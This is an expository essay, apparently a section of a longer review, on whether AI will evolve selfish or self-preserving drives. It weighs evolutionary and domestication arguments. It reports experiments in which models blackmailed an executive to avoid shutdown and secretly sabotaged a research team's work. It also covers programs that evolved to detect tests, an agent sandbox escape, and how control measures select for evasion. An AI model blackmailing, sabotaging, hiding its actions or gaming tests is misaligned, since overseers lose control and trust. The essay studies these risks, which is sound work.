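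Boudry's opponents also defend talk of AI motivations as a way to predict what AI systems do. He quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which argues that people in the leading laboratories find such talk useful and predictive. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly start from the idea that we can view advanced AI as though it had desires of its own, according to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a Computational Complexity blog post about their book. If this view predicts what AI systems do, it may not matter much whether the desires are real.

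One reader told Boudry that he was underestimating how quickly chatbots were giving way to agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Another cited a July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader called this functional self-preservation. The incident shows that a system without evolved drives can do serious harm in pursuit of a goal. But agents that were only trying to complete a task might have done the same, so the break-in alone is poor evidence that they were trying to survive.

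### Motives learned from text

Language models have no evolutionary past, but they learn from text written by people who do. A model learns to imitate the thinking of people who value their own lives, seek power and plan for the long term, and it may reproduce these patterns in situations that prompt them. Drexler calls this the mimicry channel. He thinks such patterns are less dangerous than an animal's drives because they depend on context and are easier to change.

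Heylighen expects AI to learn mostly good values from human writing, since published texts tend to condemn murder and theft. But those texts also include thrillers and many science fiction stories in which a machine fights to stay switched on. Heylighen imagines an AI that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects developers to prevent this by training models to reject such methods.

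In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments on a similar situation under the name "Agentic Misalignment". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known scenario. An AI system monitors the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. The emails show that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut the system down and is having an affair. In the test, Claude Opus 4 used the affair to threaten him.

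Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its finding that models from every developer resorted to malicious behaviour in at least some cases, when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Some blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors. The blogger skybrian, in *Teaching Claude why*, quotes Anthropic's later summary that Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail, and that Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs.

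*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the explanations the models gave. The model reasons that its main goal is to serve American interests, that decommissioning would end its ability to do so, and that it must therefore prevent this. Omohundro's chess robot would reason in almost the same way. But people have written about machines that reason like this for years, and a model could have learned the argument from their writing. The explanation also may not reveal what produced the behaviour.

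### Continuing a story or protecting a goal

The scenario has an obvious villain, a secret and a deadline, so a language model might just be continuing the story. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. This doesn't invalidate the results, but it means the 96 percent figure isn't an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary office work.

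Anthropic's researchers now favour a version of this explanation. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AI characters behave. Its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with no practice at using tools such as email, so it had not prepared Claude for the situation.

They tested this idea in two ways. First, they changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse under another name, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Second, they trained models on invented stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but training on them reduced bad behaviour in the tests. A larger set of such stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate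 from 65 percent to 19 percent.

These results show that stories influence how models behave. They don't show that the models are only telling stories, since reading different stories could also change what a model pursues. A model that plays a blackmailer while controlling a real email account still sends real threats. Whether the model is playing a role or pursuing a goal matters mainly for predicting when the behaviour will return. To tell which it is doing, researchers would need to vary how dramatic the scenario is separately from what the system stands to lose.

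For example, they could keep the affair and the scheming executive but tell the AI that its replacement will pursue exactly the same goal. They could also remove the drama, so that the AI learns from a dull maintenance log that a routine update will end its task half finished, and finds a setting that would delay the update. In a further version of the dull scenario, the replacement finishes the task. The three explanations predict different results:

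| What drives the behaviour | Dramatic setting, replacement pursues the same goal | Dull setting, shutdown ends the task | Dull setting, replacement finishes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| Protecting a goal | Complies | Resists | Complies |
| A drive to survive | Resists | Resists | Resists |

Resistance in the last column would be the hardest result for Zador and LeCun to explain, particularly if it persisted across many settings and wordings. Resistance only in the middle column would support Omohundro and Russell, whose argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct. Models could show a mixture, so researchers would have to compare rates. The experiment with names changed a story cue but not the stakes, so it can show that the cue matters but can't rule out the other two explanations.

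### Newer models

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. This supports Drexler's claim that developers can change learned patterns, but a perfect score on one test may not mean that a model behaves well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test after training on similar scenarios, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations.

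How developers train the behaviour away also seems to matter. When the researchers trained a model on thousands of examples in which an AI declined to do something unethical, its average rate of bad behaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The researchers got a similar improvement with a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. They warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tried.

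The newest experiments, reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found other kinds of misconduct in current models. One simulation placed an AI agent in a research team that planned to alter a model in a way the agent had objected to. The researchers ran it 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs. Open interference was more common. Several models blocked or changed the work without permission and then told the team, one of them in 13 of its 20 runs.

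The agent in this simulation was objecting to what the team planned to do to a model and did not face shutdown itself, so the results provide little evidence about a drive to survive. They do count against the idea that a model selected for usefulness will reliably submit. Heylighen could reply that the agents were applying ethical values they had learned from people, and most of them did interfere openly. But an AI system that overrides its operators for ethical reasons is still not under their control.

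Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference far too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour. Lynch and colleagues also caution that they were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario while trying it on particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model that behaved well here might have failed in a scenario adjusted while testing that model.

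## The view that human-made competitors are more dangerous than evolved ones

Heylighen expects AI to be submissive because people keep the systems that satisfy them. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, agrees that people choose which systems to keep, but he reaches the opposite conclusion because those people are also competing with one another. He thinks companies and armies will copy whichever systems help them win, even if those systems deceive people, gather power and are hard to switch off.

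Hendrycks argues from two premises, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps something spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. The killers leave more offspring, so the behaviour spreads, even though no lion is trying to increase its fitness.

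### Selection in a market

Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Systems vary, because companies adapt them to different jobs and give them different rules. New systems resemble older ones, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods that worked, and imitate their rivals. Some systems spread further than others, because customers adopt one product and abandon another. He gives web browsers as an example of this evolution. Microsoft's Internet Explorer was once dominant, but people left it as it became slow, insecure and bad at handling newer websites. Microsoft's present browser uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

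Recipes and hairstyles also meet the conditions for natural selection, so meeting them shows only that some variants will spread. For natural selection to dominate AI development, it would have to outpace developers' efforts to correct what it produces. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites because it describes selection without referring to genes, can be used to compare these effects. It splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to unequal copying and a part due to differences between originals and their copies.

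Suppose half of all AI agents hide their mistakes, and people make 12 copies of each dishonest agent for every 10 copies of an honest one. In the next generation, 12 agents in 22, or about 55 percent, hide their mistakes. But if developers catch and retrain one in ten of the dishonest copies each generation, the share first falls to 49 percent and eventually settles at 40 percent. To get rid of the trait, they would have to catch more than one in six. Hendrycks doesn't estimate these rates for real systems.

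He does expect competition to weaken the correction. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options and will sometimes do better. Managers check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without an error they stop, because checking costs money.

War increases the pressure. In one of Hendrycks's examples, commanders believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, but that holding back while the enemy doesn't means certain defeat. They may well accept the risk, and the enemy's commanders face the same choice.

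Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later systems learned for themselves and performed better, but their makers understood them less. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the newer systems are more selfish. A system that nobody fully understands could still be harmless.

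### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect humans

Evolution has also produced altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and worker ants tend a queen's young without ever having their own. Hendrycks argues that most of the mechanisms behind such behaviour would not lead AIs to be altruistic towards humans.

One mechanism is kinship. A gene for helping relatives can spread because relatives are likely to carry it too. It spreads when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, is greater than the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours helping a sibling if the benefit is more than twice the loss. Two identical copies of an AI system would have a relatedness of 1, so selection would favour their helping each other whenever the benefit exceeded the loss. Hendrycks points out that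 we are far more closely related to cows than to any AI. Kinship could therefore make AI systems loyal to one another and indifferent to us.

Animals also help others when they are likely to be repaid or to gain a reputation for being helpful. Hendrycks thinks this would protect humans only while we had something to offer AI, and notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. We may have something to offer for a long time, given how much AI relies on people to keep it running.

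Cooperative groups may also outcompete quarrelsome ones. But this would help humans only if groups that included them did better than all-AI groups, and competition between groups can make them hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but brutally attack other troops.

Hendrycks argues that moral reasoning would stop intelligent machines from harming people only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans when AIs applied them, and the AIs acted on them. An AI that believed it should maximize total pleasure, for example, might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds.

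### What Hendrycks would do about it

Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He says unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives it, and he proposes several safeguards in case that doesn't happen.

Developers could reward good behaviour in training, but rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. In Paris in 1908, a dog reportedly jumped into the Seine to save a drowning child and received a steak. It rescued more children and received more steaks, until people realized that it was pushing them in. Tests can also be unreliable. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests, and an AI that could recognize a test might likewise behave well only while being tested.

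Another safeguard is an artificial conscience, a separate program that examines the actions an agent is considering and blocks harmful ones. The agent must not be able to disable it. Developers could also try to read a system's internal beliefs and check whether it reports them honestly, but Hendrycks expects selection to favour systems that deceive themselves. A system that believes its dangerous plan is safe would pass the check.

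Hendrycks's most ambitious proposal is a "Leviathan", a group of AIs with different aims that would band together against any member that tried to seize power. It would work only if no single AI were stronger than the rest combined, and it would be a disaster if the group turned on humans. He therefore wants the group to remain dependent on people. But AIs could often work more efficiently without us, so selection would push against that arrangement as well. He recommends using several safeguards at once, in the hope that some will work where others fail.

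### Breeders and ecosystems

Hendrycks treats the market as already subject to natural selection. *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in April 2026, focuses more on who controls the copying. Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry wrote it with AI researcher Luc Steels. Evolvable AI means systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves evolve by selection.

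In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction. Researchers already evolve the instructions they give language models. They start with many versions, test each on a set of problems, keep the best and alter those to produce the next round. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the paper, lists two such programs, Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt. It also describes AutoML-Zero, which started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning. Boudry's response to the paper, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, notes that researchers also use such methods on full models.

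In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria. Systems that survive and spread in an open environment become more common, including those that steal resources or evade restrictions. Müller and colleagues regard this scenario as the much more dangerous one. Their main evidence about it comes from programs that ran on a single computer more than thirty years ago.

Tom Ray was a graduate student working on rainforest vines when a stranger from MIT's AI laboratory mentioned to him that a computer program could copy itself. According to *The artificial life lesson*, Ray immediately thought of adding mutation. In 1990 he wrote Tierra, a virtual computer with about thirty instructions. Each program occupied its own block of memory and copied itself one instruction at a time, with occasional errors. The programs competed for memory and processor time. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*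 explains that the only selective pressure was for rapid copying, and since shorter programs take less time to copy, the programs became shorter and shorter.

Then some programs evolved that had no copying instructions of their own and ran their neighbours' instead. Ray had not written any of these parasites. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that other programs became immune to the parasites, some began to exploit them, and eventually some programs cooperated. Cheats then evolved that exploited the cooperators.

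Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve among programs without anyone intending it. A theoretical paper, *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argues that a population of evolving replicators can stay free of parasites only temporarily. But the parasites in Tierra could exploit only other programs, not Ray, who could switch off the computer whenever he liked. To endanger people, AI systems would need to be able to use humans as a resource or compete with them for one.

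Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems could do both. The rabies virus is far simpler than any mammal, but it changes the behaviour of infected animals in ways that help it spread. They think AI could similarly exploit human weaknesses, such as the desire for affection, well before it became more intelligent than us. The rabies virus evolved by infecting enormous numbers of animals, most of which it failed to manipulate perfectly, and AI would also need to try things out on people. Chatbots can do this, since companies can see which versions people keep talking to.

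*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, presents the biologists' simpler argument that AI and humanity share resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert some that we need to survive. This assumes that nothing else limits the system's growth. Predators, disease and shortages keep most organisms from taking over their surroundings, and people could impose similar limits on AI.

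### Why AI might evolve faster

Müller and colleagues give three reasons to expect AI to evolve faster than organisms. The first is that it can pass on what it learns. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built at the forge, but a developer can save the improvements a model has made through training and start the next model from there. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, extends the comparison to human culture, because a language model trained on people's writing picks up habits of speech they have acquired.

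Working parts can also move between systems. Developers can train a small add-on for one model and attach it to a similar one, or merge two models into a third. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares this with bacteria that gain antibiotic resistance by taking up genes from quite different bacteria. These bacteria don't have to wait for the right mutation, because it has already occurred in another lineage.

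Third, changes to an AI can be deliberate. Most mutations in an organism are useless or harmful, and selection has to sort through them. A language model could work out what ability it lacked, then find code that provides it and add that code. People already do this for AIs.

How fast AI systems evolve depends on which part is changing. Researchers can test and revise a prompt within minutes, but training a large model can take months and a great deal of money. Hendrycks imagines millions or billions of AI generations within one human lifetime, which is more plausible for prompts and small programs than for complete models. Fast evolution also gives developers more opportunities to correct mistakes, as long as they control the process.

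### Containment and antibiotic resistance

One response to these dangers is to stop AI systems from copying themselves. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control will select most strongly for whatever helps a system escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and one in every hundred million is resistant to a drug. The drug kills all but ten, which can then multiply until almost the whole infection is resistant. Similarly, a company that deleted every AI system it caught making unauthorized copies would be left with those it hadn't caught.

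Digital organisms have already done something like this. The computer scientist Charles Ofria helped to develop Avida, a successor to Tierra that rewards programs for performing logical tasks. To prevent his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that had sped up. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying while it lasted, then copied quickly once they had passed. The biologist Paul Rainey (2023) finds it concerning that programs much less sophisticated than today's AI can defeat researchers' intentions.

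However, the comparison holds only if the systems that evade control keep reproducing and their copies inherit the ability to evade it. If a single AI escaped and was then deleted, along with any copies, selection would have nothing to act on. The comparison also depends on the number of systems. A billion bacteria are likely to include a few with a one-in-a-hundred-million trait, but a few thousand AI systems probably wouldn't include any, unless the trait is more common among them or they can work out how to evade control.

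Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI must be absolute and complete. Tuberculosis treatment suggests a less demanding standard. Doctors often use several drugs at once. If one bacterium in a hundred million resists each of two drugs, and the resistances are independent, only one in ten million billion resists both, so an infection of a billion bacteria will almost certainly contain no bacterium resistant to both. Hendrycks advises combining safeguards for the same reason. This reasoning fails if a single trait lets an AI defeat every safeguard, and skill at deceiving people might be such a trait.

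### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues also see a danger in the breeder scenario, though a smaller one. Farmers have bred cows for milk and wheat for larger grains, and neither trait helps them escape. Developers select AI systems mainly for intelligence, which might help the systems escape. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' website, adds that humans have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. Developers can also select for obedience, but only if they can recognize it.

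In their July exchange with Boudry in PNAS, Müller and colleagues argued that this would become harder. As systems grow more complex, developers can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Passing 10,000 independent tests without a failure gives 95 percent confidence only that a system's failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean about 300 failures in a million uses. More testing would lower that limit, but only for situations that resemble the tests.

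### AI compared with an evolved rival

Hendrycks argues that AI has large advantages over humans in any competition. Computer chips run at least a million times faster than neurons. If thinking sped up by the same factor, an AI would have the equivalent of about 11 days to think about each second of a conversation. It could also coordinate with millions of other AIs, whereas a person can maintain only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships. *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals were much more evenly matched in both respects.

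Some differences between AI and an evolved rival exist because people make AI, and others only because AI is digital. Two hypothetical rivals help separate these differences. A program that evolved on an alien computer without any designer would be digital but not human-made. The reverse would be true of a Neanderthal that scientists brought back in a laboratory.

| | *Homo sapiens* as a rival to Neanderthals | AI as a rival to humans | Source of the difference |
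|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of copying | Nine months of pregnancy and many years of childhood | Copying a file is quick, but running the copy takes chips and power | Digital |
| Inheritance | A mixture of two parents' genes, plus what children learn | Exact copies, exchangeable parts and saved training | Mostly digital |
| Bodily needs | Food, water and shelter, much like Neanderthals | Electricity, cooling and hardware | Digital |
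| Dependence on the other side | None | People supply the power, chips and maintenance | Human-made |
| Overlap in work | Probably hunted some of the same animals | Developers aim to automate human jobs | Human-made |

The differences in the first two rows make AI the more dangerous rival, but they would also apply to the alien program. Copying gives an advantage only when there is hardware to run the copies. A model that could copy itself a thousand times in an hour would still need a thousand times as much computing power to run all the copies.

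AI's physical needs differ from those of an evolved competitor, which could make it less dangerous or more so. AI doesn't eat, so it has no reason to compete with people for farmland or game. But it uses electricity, and a competitor can do harm without needing the same resources. For example, cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen, made much of the Earth hostile to earlier organisms that could not tolerate it.

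As long as AI depends on people, that dependence makes it safer than an evolved rival. Müller and colleagues accept that AI still relies on humans to maintain it.

Human origin adds danger most clearly where AI and people do the same work. Much of people's influence comes from companies and governments needing their work, and automation could take that influence away. Hendrycks sees each automated job as a sign that selection is favouring AI over people. This goes too far, because an employer can replace a worker with a machine and keep full control of it. The worker still loses some influence, however, and it makes little difference to them whether the machine or its owner gains it.

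Another difference that comes from being human-made is that language models are trained on human writing. An alien would have to learn how to persuade people after it arrived, but a language model starts with an enormous record of people persuading one another. That record may also have taught it human values, so this difference could lower the danger as well as raise it.

### From successful product to selfish agent

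Hendrycks's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that a market selects AI systems to the claim that the survivors will be selfish. By his definition, almost any successful product is somewhat selfish, since it spreads and its competitors lose sales. Chrome spread across the world in this way without seeking power over anyone. So his conclusion that the most influential AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans doesn't follow.

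Internet Explorer is an even better test of Hendrycks's expectation that selection will favour systems that are hard to remove, because Microsoft prevented users from removing it. Some websites also required it. Being hard to remove probably delayed its decline, but people still stopped using it because other browsers worked better. Microsoft had also made it hard to remove for Microsoft's own benefit, not the browser's.

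*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Boudry, Quillette, 2026) argues that selection alone doesn't imply selfishness, because the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Hendrycks's list of traits that might help an AI spread includes being useful, appearing useful, preserving itself and gaining power. A market can reward any of these traits, and people buy most products because they are useful.

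The others are likely to spread when buyers can't tell the difference. A buyer learns in the first storm whether an umbrella works, but may not know for twenty years whether financial advice was good. In the meantime, a confident adviser may attract more clients than an honest one. Much of the work that companies want to give to AI is more like financial advice. Training has a similar weakness, since a system that has more information than the people who rate its answers can get higher ratings by telling them what they expect to hear.

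Competition can also reward agents that harm people other than their buyers. A company may welcome an agent that cheats its rivals or misleads its customers. This agent gains influence for its owner, and Hendrycks tends to treat it as a step towards an agent that gains influence for itself. But an owner has good reason to keep an agent that serves the owner and delete one that serves itself. This distinction becomes less reliable as owners hand over more decisions, since an agent that controls a bank account, hires staff and reports on its own performance can do a lot before anyone notices.

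Müller and colleagues make a narrower claim than Hendrycks. They expect selfish behaviour by default only in an ecosystem, where copying, heredity, variation and selection operate together in the open. A market falls between their breeder and ecosystem scenarios, because people decide whether to buy, copy or delete each AI system but no one decides which traits become common among all of them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction between breeders and ecosystems especially useful, but ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system is evolvable enough to need special controls.

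## The view that AI is being domesticated

A market is hard to place between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios, but Boudry and Simon Friederich, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, think today's AI clearly fits the breeder scenario. In *The selfish machine*, their paper in *Philosophical Studies*, they accept Hendrycks's claim that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions, but note that dogs meet them too. Most breeds are still gentle with people, because people kill dogs that attack them or at least stop those dogs from breeding.

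Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks changes what he means by "natural selection" partway through his argument. He first uses Lewontin's definition to show that AI undergoes natural selection, and that definition covers a farmer choosing a bull as well as a drought killing antelope. But when he argues that selection will make AI selfish, he relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody does the choosing. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree, but think it matters a great deal for predicting how AI will behave.

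### Darwinian spaces

They describe the difference using an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in a 2009 book that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several ways at once. He treated each way as a dimension, so that every population has a position in a "Darwinian space".

One dimension is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Useful variants disappear before they can spread if copying is too sloppy, and nothing new appears if it is perfect. Another is how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. A third is whether small changes in an organism make small changes in its fitness. A slightly thicker coat keeps a fox slightly warmer, so selection can gradually thicken the fur. A combination lock can't be solved gradually like this, because a guess with one wrong digit doesn't even partly open it.

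Wild animals are close to fully Darwinian. Computer viruses are less so, because although the most infectious ones spread, most never mutate, and people design them. Empires are another marginal case, since they grow at their neighbours' expense but don't reproduce.

For Boudry and Friederich, the most important dimension is how much foresight guides the process. Foresight can affect which variants appear, which variants multiply, or both. Plant breeders sometimes bombard plants with radiation to cause random mutations, then keep the few results they like. They have no control over the mutations, but they still decide what the crop becomes. Boudry and Friederich therefore think guided selection matters more than guided variation. On their account, AI differs from wild animals in most of these respects, and from farm animals in some:

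| | Wild foxes | Dairy cattle | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The same, but the farmer picks the parents | Mostly engineers' changes, including some trial and error |
| Inheritance | From two parents | From two parents | From earlier models and from rivals' ideas |
| Typical size of a change | Small | Small | Anything from a small adjustment to a complete redesign |
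| What decides which variants multiply | Surviving and finding a mate | The farmer's choice | Choices by companies, customers and regulators |

If this is right, we can't infer that AI will be selfish just because wild animals usually are. But we still don't know what AI will be like, since that depends on what the breeders want and how well they can breed for it. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that bred AI weapons for killing would have domesticated them, in the sense that it controlled their reproduction. People have also bred dogs for aggression, and some of those dogs attack their owners.

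### Competition that rewards safety

Hendrycks expects competition to override the breeders' good intentions. Boudry and Friederich respond with examples of older technologies that became safe under competition. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources by deaths per unit of energy, although early critics expected competing suppliers to let safety standards slip.

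These cases show that competition can coexist with rising safety, but customers were not the only cause. In his essay version of *The selfish machine*, Boudry attributes the trend in nuclear power mainly to the public's fear of radiation and the technology's own safety. The paper lists regulation and liability law alongside customers' preferences. Failures are also easier to notice in aviation than in much AI work, because a plane crash is impossible to miss.

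Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences between reactors and AI. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI could do harm in ways nobody has thought of. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that neither difference would favour selfish systems in particular. That seems right, but both would make it harder to notice selfishness that arose for some other reason.

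The essay extends the argument to rivalry between states. A government may want killer robots, but not ones that kill its own soldiers, so it has a good reason to select for obedience. The commanders Hendrycks describes would have the same reason, yet they risk losing control of their weapons to avoid defeat.

### Christiano's limit

Paul Christiano had earlier compared AI training to breeding, using a different argument, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky. He called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training an AI, mainly because developers can deliberately shape the training. He thought animal breeding was a better analogy, and when he made that comparison, he imagined people breeding humans for friendliness.

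He drew only a tentative conclusion from the breeding comparison. He thought that if the cleverest friendly people kept running the process carefully, it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. Someone can prefer this comparison and still be very worried about AI, as he is. His post begins by agreeing with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

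### The farm foxes

The best-known experiment in breeding animals for behaviour began in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to repeat the domestication of the dog with silver foxes, a dark variety of red fox. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and bred only foxes that responded warmly to an experimenter, for example by whining and wagging their tails. About 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females in each generation qualified, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*.

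Most of the original foxes reacted to people with fear, aggression or both, though a few were curious about the experimenter's gloved hand. *Human Social Evolution* reports that several generations later, the foxes were eager for human contact. They also had floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts, and no longer mated strictly by season. After 50 years of selection, more than half of the foxes showed the traits associated with domestication, according to *Evolution of the sheep coat*.

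Belyaev's team didn't need to know which genes made a fox friendly. This is encouraging for AI developers, who don't fully understand their models either. But the team was free to ignore everything except tameness. A company that wants the best programming assistant can't easily discard seven models in eight for being slightly unfriendly, especially if the best programmer is among them. Müller and colleagues similarly argue in their July reply to Boudry that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse.

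Critics have since pointed out that the foxes were not wild when Belyaev started, because fur farmers had already bred them in captivity for about 50 years. *Fear and Foxes* traces some of their ancestors to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had foxes that had beautiful fur and reproduced in captivity. *Being a Dog* says that Belyaev's foxes came from a Canadian population selected for docility over more than 50 generations. If so, others had begun domesticating the foxes before Belyaev, and his results make domestication look faster than it is.

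Researchers also dispute why the foxes' bodies changed. Belyaev's supporters think that selection for tameness caused the floppy ears and other physical changes. *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence for a general "domestication syndrome" problematic, and *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a rival explanation. If tameness did bring other traits with it, AI developers should expect side effects when they select for one kind of behaviour. The foxes became tamer with people whichever explanation is right.

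### What breeding leaves in place

Breeders have been less successful at removing an animal's basic motives. In one experiment, researchers selected red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans. The birds became calmer and got on better with one another, but wanted to perch and bathe in dust as much as before. Farm pigs still try to build nests. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* concludes that domestication mostly changes how readily an animal performs a behaviour and seldom removes it.

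Boudry makes the same point about self-preservation. Sheep, cattle and pigs are far more docile than their wild ancestors, yet after thousands of years of breeding they still struggle when someone tries to kill them. He thinks AI developers should aim for something more like the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which recommends its own shoulder to diners. He says even that comparison may make AI sound too much like an animal, because the cow presumably had wild ancestors with desires of their own.

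An AI has no such ancestors, so there may be no survival instinct to breed out. But before developers train a language model to be polite and honest, it has already learned from human writing how people lie, threaten and bargain for their lives. Later training might only make it less ready to do these things, as selection made the junglefowl less ready to panic. This pattern fits the Claude model that almost never blackmailed anyone in a familiar test but behaved worse in very different situations. That example doesn't prove that the pattern is general, and developers can keep training their models.

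### Animals that escape

Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. By this standard, cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them roam freely and choose their own mates. Some archaeologists reject this standard. In *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, Spengler and Oliveira (2026) criticize definitions that rely on human control and treat domestication as a kind of evolution that happens to whole populations. On their view, a cat that moves to the woods still belongs to a domesticated species.

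For AI, the important question is what happens to a population when the control ends, whatever we call it. Spengler remembers often seeing cats deep in the forests of upstate New York when he was growing up. They fled from people but were a serious threat to songbirds and grouse. Today a feral cat would be rare there, because conservation has allowed coyotes to multiply. Spengler and Oliveira add that feral horses live in places where people have wiped out the large predators.

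The cats had lost their owners without becoming dangerous to humans, though they harmed other animals. A predator eventually reduced their numbers, although nobody had regained control over their breeding. This gives some support to Boudry's hope that other AIs could keep escaped ones in check. It also suggests that the harm an escaped population does depends heavily on which other species live in the area.

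One of Boudry's readers thought that escaped AI might stay fairly docile. The reader compared a wolf, which is wild, with a feral dog, which descends from animals that people bred and still wags its tail. No AIs are wild, though some could become feral. The comparison is less reassuring about later generations than about the first ones after an escape, because if people were trying to delete the AIs, the docile ones would be easiest to find and would leave fewer copies.

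Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would be dangerous if they competed for survival over many generations with nobody in charge. They expect that such systems would develop animal-like drives, including resistance to being switched off. Their example comes from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army breeding the ultimate soldier in "Robotic Park", a walled jungle where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce.

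Boudry and Friederich also describe a way for AI to leave human control without undergoing blind evolution. A very intelligent system might plan its own successors, choosing which features to keep, and have no reason to submit to a process as slow and clumsy as natural selection. They take this as a reason to doubt that blind selection will shape the future. But people would still have lost control, so the argument counts against only one route to a takeover. While they worked on the paper, Friederich became less worried about the evolutionary route but remained worried about others. Boudry now takes the evolutionary scenarios more seriously than he did before.

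### The 2026 dispute

Müller and colleagues objected to the comparison with domestic animals when they published their paper on evolvable AI in April 2026. Boudry answered in Quillette in May, then condensed his answer into a letter to PNAS called "Domesticated, not feral". In their reply of 2 July, the three researchers noted that he agreed with them about the danger of uncontrolled evolution but thought they had "overstated" how close it was. Boudry published a further response online.

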